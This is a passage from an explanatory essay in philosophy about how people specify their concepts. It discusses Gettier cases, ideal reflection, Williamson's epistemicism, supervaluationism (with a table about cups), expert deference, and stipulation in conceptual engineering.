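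Readers who had accepted the definition gave it up and kept their verdict that Smith did not know. If they had been applying the definition, they would have said that he did. This suggests their definition was a hypothesis about their own concept, which they tested on their reactions to cases much as an observer would.

Finding a better definition proved difficult. One proposal adds that the belief must not rest on a falsehood, which excludes Smith's because he relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job. But in a case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976, a man drives through an area full of fake barns that look real from the road. He happens to look at the only real one and thinks, "That's a barn." He has not inferred this from anything false, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it, while others think he does.

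The usual verdict about cases like Smith's, that the person does not know, seems to be widely shared, and it is better evidence about what "knowledge" covers than the definitions people offer. In 2017 Edouard Machery and his colleagues found that most people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States gave this verdict in Gettier cases. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich had reported that about a quarter of Western students, but more than half of East Asian students, said that the person in such a case did know. However, they had asked only 23 East Asian students, and later researchers failed to reproduce the difference.

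### What an ideal thinker would say

The philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson made a much stronger claim in "Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation" (2001). They argued that anyone who has a concept could work out what it applies to, if they had enough information about the world and reflected ideally. The information must be stated without using the concept itself. Gettier told his readers about the coins and the job without saying whether Smith's belief was knowledge, and they could judge that it wasn't without further investigation. Similarly, someone who knew all about the chemistry, appearance and location of the liquid in lakes could conclude that water is H<sub>2</sub>O.

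On this view, a person could in principle specify her concept without defining it, by judging whether it applies in every possible situation. The list of judgments would be far too long to write down, but it would capture more of the concept than any definition she could state. She would also learn something about her concept by making these judgments, since they would follow from what she already understood.

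Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that such verdicts also depend on general standards for choosing theories. To conclude that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, rather than something else that is always found with it, we need to prefer the simpler theory, and that preference does not seem to be part of the concept of water. Chalmers and Jackson can answer that an ideal thinker would also have the right standards. But then her verdicts would reflect both her concept and her standards, and two people with the same concept could give different verdicts if more than one set of standards were rational.

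The islanders are a harder case for Chalmers and Jackson. Edwin ends up with the same facts about the aeroplane in both histories but reaches opposite verdicts. An ideal thinker could avoid this by considering all the facts at once, but she would still have to choose between "only aves can fly" and "all aves are alive", and Edwin's earlier use of the word supports both equally. She might well conclude that his concept leaves the case open. Chalmers and Jackson could count that as a correct verdict, but this weakens their claim. Ideal reflection would tell people which cases their concepts decide, but those concepts might not decide every case.

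Ideal reflection also has the same weakness as the ideal conditions proposed for Jones's "plus". If "ideal" just means answering as one's concept requires, the claim is empty, and otherwise nobody knows what Edwin would say. Long reflection might also change his concept, as the student changed hers when she made up a rule about furniture.

### A sharp line that nobody can know

Even someone who knows all about container 11 may be unsure what to call it. Jackman (2020) sets out three claims that seem to conflict over such cases: that meanings are completely determinate, that the use of a word always fits more than one meaning, and that use determines meaning. Philosophers disagree about which to give up.

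The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that "cup" has a sharp boundary but that people cannot know where it is. His main argument is that a contradiction follows if "This is a cup" is neither true nor false when said of some container. The sentence is true if the container is a cup and false if it is not. So if the sentence were neither true nor false, the container would not be a cup and would also not fail to be one.

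He also explains why nobody could find the boundary. Suppose containers up to 11.3 centimetres tall are cups, and a woman happens to believe this. The boundary depends in an extremely complicated way on how everybody uses the word "cup". If people had used it very slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 11.4 centimetres, but she would still have believed it was at 11.3. Her belief is true only by luck, so, like Smith's belief about the coins, it is not knowledge.

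If Williamson is right, a person who is asked to specify her concept and draws a line is guessing at a fact that already exists. She will almost certainly guess wrong, and if she keeps to her line afterwards, she has replaced her concept with a slightly different one. His view also implies that Edwin changes the meaning of "ave" without noticing in at least one of the two histories. It is hard to see how people's habits could select 11.3 centimetres over 11.4, and Williamson does not claim to explain this. He thinks the connection is too complicated for us to expect to trace it.

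### Several acceptable lines

Supervaluationists, whose view Kit Fine developed in 1975, think our use of a vague word permits several boundaries and makes none of them the correct one. They count a sentence as true if it is true on every permitted boundary, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. If a person's use of "cup" permits a cut-off in any of the five places between containers 8 and 13, then it is neither true nor false that container 10 is a cup, and the same goes for containers 9, 11 and 12.

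| Statement | Cut-off after 8 | After 9 | After 10 | After 11 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container 8 is a cup | true | true | true | true | true |
| Container 11 is a cup | false | false | false | true | true |
| If 11 is a cup, then so is 10 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 11 is a cup or it is not | true | true | true | true | true |
| Some container is a cup and the next tallest is not | true | true | true | true | true |

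"Container 11 is a cup" is neither true nor false, but the other four statements are true. Supervaluationists avoid Williamson's contradiction because they call a statement true only if it holds on every acceptable boundary, not just one.

The last row shows the strangest consequence. It is true that some container is the last cup, but it is not true of any particular container that it is the last cup. Critics also ask what decides which boundaries are acceptable. If it is doubtful whether a boundary after container 12 is acceptable, the range of acceptable boundaries is vague too.

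On a supervaluationist view, asking a person to specify her concept can reveal the range of lines it allows. If she says that any line between containers 8 and 13 would be fine, her report is accurate, and an observer who recorded a single cut-off would be describing her wrongly. If the observer insists on one line, she can pick one without contradicting anything she has said before, but doing so makes her concept more precise. The same account fits Edwin, whose earlier use of "ave" permitted both "bird" and "flying thing".

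### Leaving it to the experts

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of an elm was the same as his idea of a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which ordinary speakers rely on others who can tell the trees apart.

If we asked Putnam to specify his concept of an elm, he would describe a large tree that loses its leaves in winter. That would tell us what he believes about elms, but not which trees the word covers, since his description also fits beeches. A botanist could find out which trees are elms by examining them, and Putnam would accept the botanist's corrections. Putnam also held that "gold" applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as ordinary samples of gold, even if no expert yet knows what that nature is.

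Waismann used as an example of open texture an imagined substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers now think that words like "gold" do not have open texture, because nature sets their boundaries and scientists can discover them. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this view of nature, but they doubt that scientists need words with meanings precise enough to settle every possible case. They also note that people classify things for different purposes, so a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce while a biologist groups them with oranges.

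Experts sometimes have to choose what a word covers, too. Until the 1910s chemists treated atomic weight as an important mark of an element. They then found that atoms of lead can have different weights, and went on to classify atoms by nuclear charge. They may have discovered what "lead" had always meant, or they may have decided it then, as the naturalists did with zebras. Appealing to experts also helps little with the containers on the table. Jones would have reason to accept a botanist's ruling on an elm, but not a potter's ruling on container 11, even if the potter knows a great deal about cups.

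### Deciding the case

When a word's meaning doesn't settle whether it covers a case, people often decide by stipulation. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Shapiro and Roberts note that speakers can also let a word acquire two senses, one that includes the new case and one that does not, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

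If a case was open until somebody decided it, specifying the concept creates an answer. Some answers can still be better than others. Astronomers can give reasons for classing Pluto with other small icy bodies, and a legislator can give reasons for or against counting an electric wheelchair as a vehicle. These reasons support adopting a particular boundary, but they don't show that the concept already had it.

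Jackman thinks such decisions explain how meanings can be determinate even though use never fully settles them. In his view, speakers' commitment to determinate meanings is like a promise to bring home milk, which the speaker undertakes to make true, rather than a prediction of snow, which only describes the future. Speakers undertake to settle cases as they come up and to treat the results as part of what they meant. A court does something similar when it decides whether a ban on vehicles in a park applies to electric wheelchairs and presents its decision as an interpretation of the existing rule. This describes the practice well, but promising to settle every future case does not settle those cases now.

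A stipulation also leaves gaps, because its own words have open texture. Kripke's sceptic would reinterpret them even in familiar cases. Other people may also not accept the stipulation. The student who decides what she will mean by "furniture" cannot decide it for the rest of her university. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, raises this difficulty for conceptual engineering, the project of designing better concepts instead of only analysing the ones people have. Someone must have the authority to recommend the new concept, and others must be willing to use it.

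An observer who asks someone what her word covers in a new case therefore needs to find out whether she is reporting what it already covered or deciding now. Her confidence is not a good guide, as Edwin's case shows. The observer can learn more by describing the same case in different ways, either to her or to similar people who have not yet considered it. If the answers agree, they probably come from how these people already used the word. If the answers depend on which feature the observer mentions first, the question probably helped produce them.
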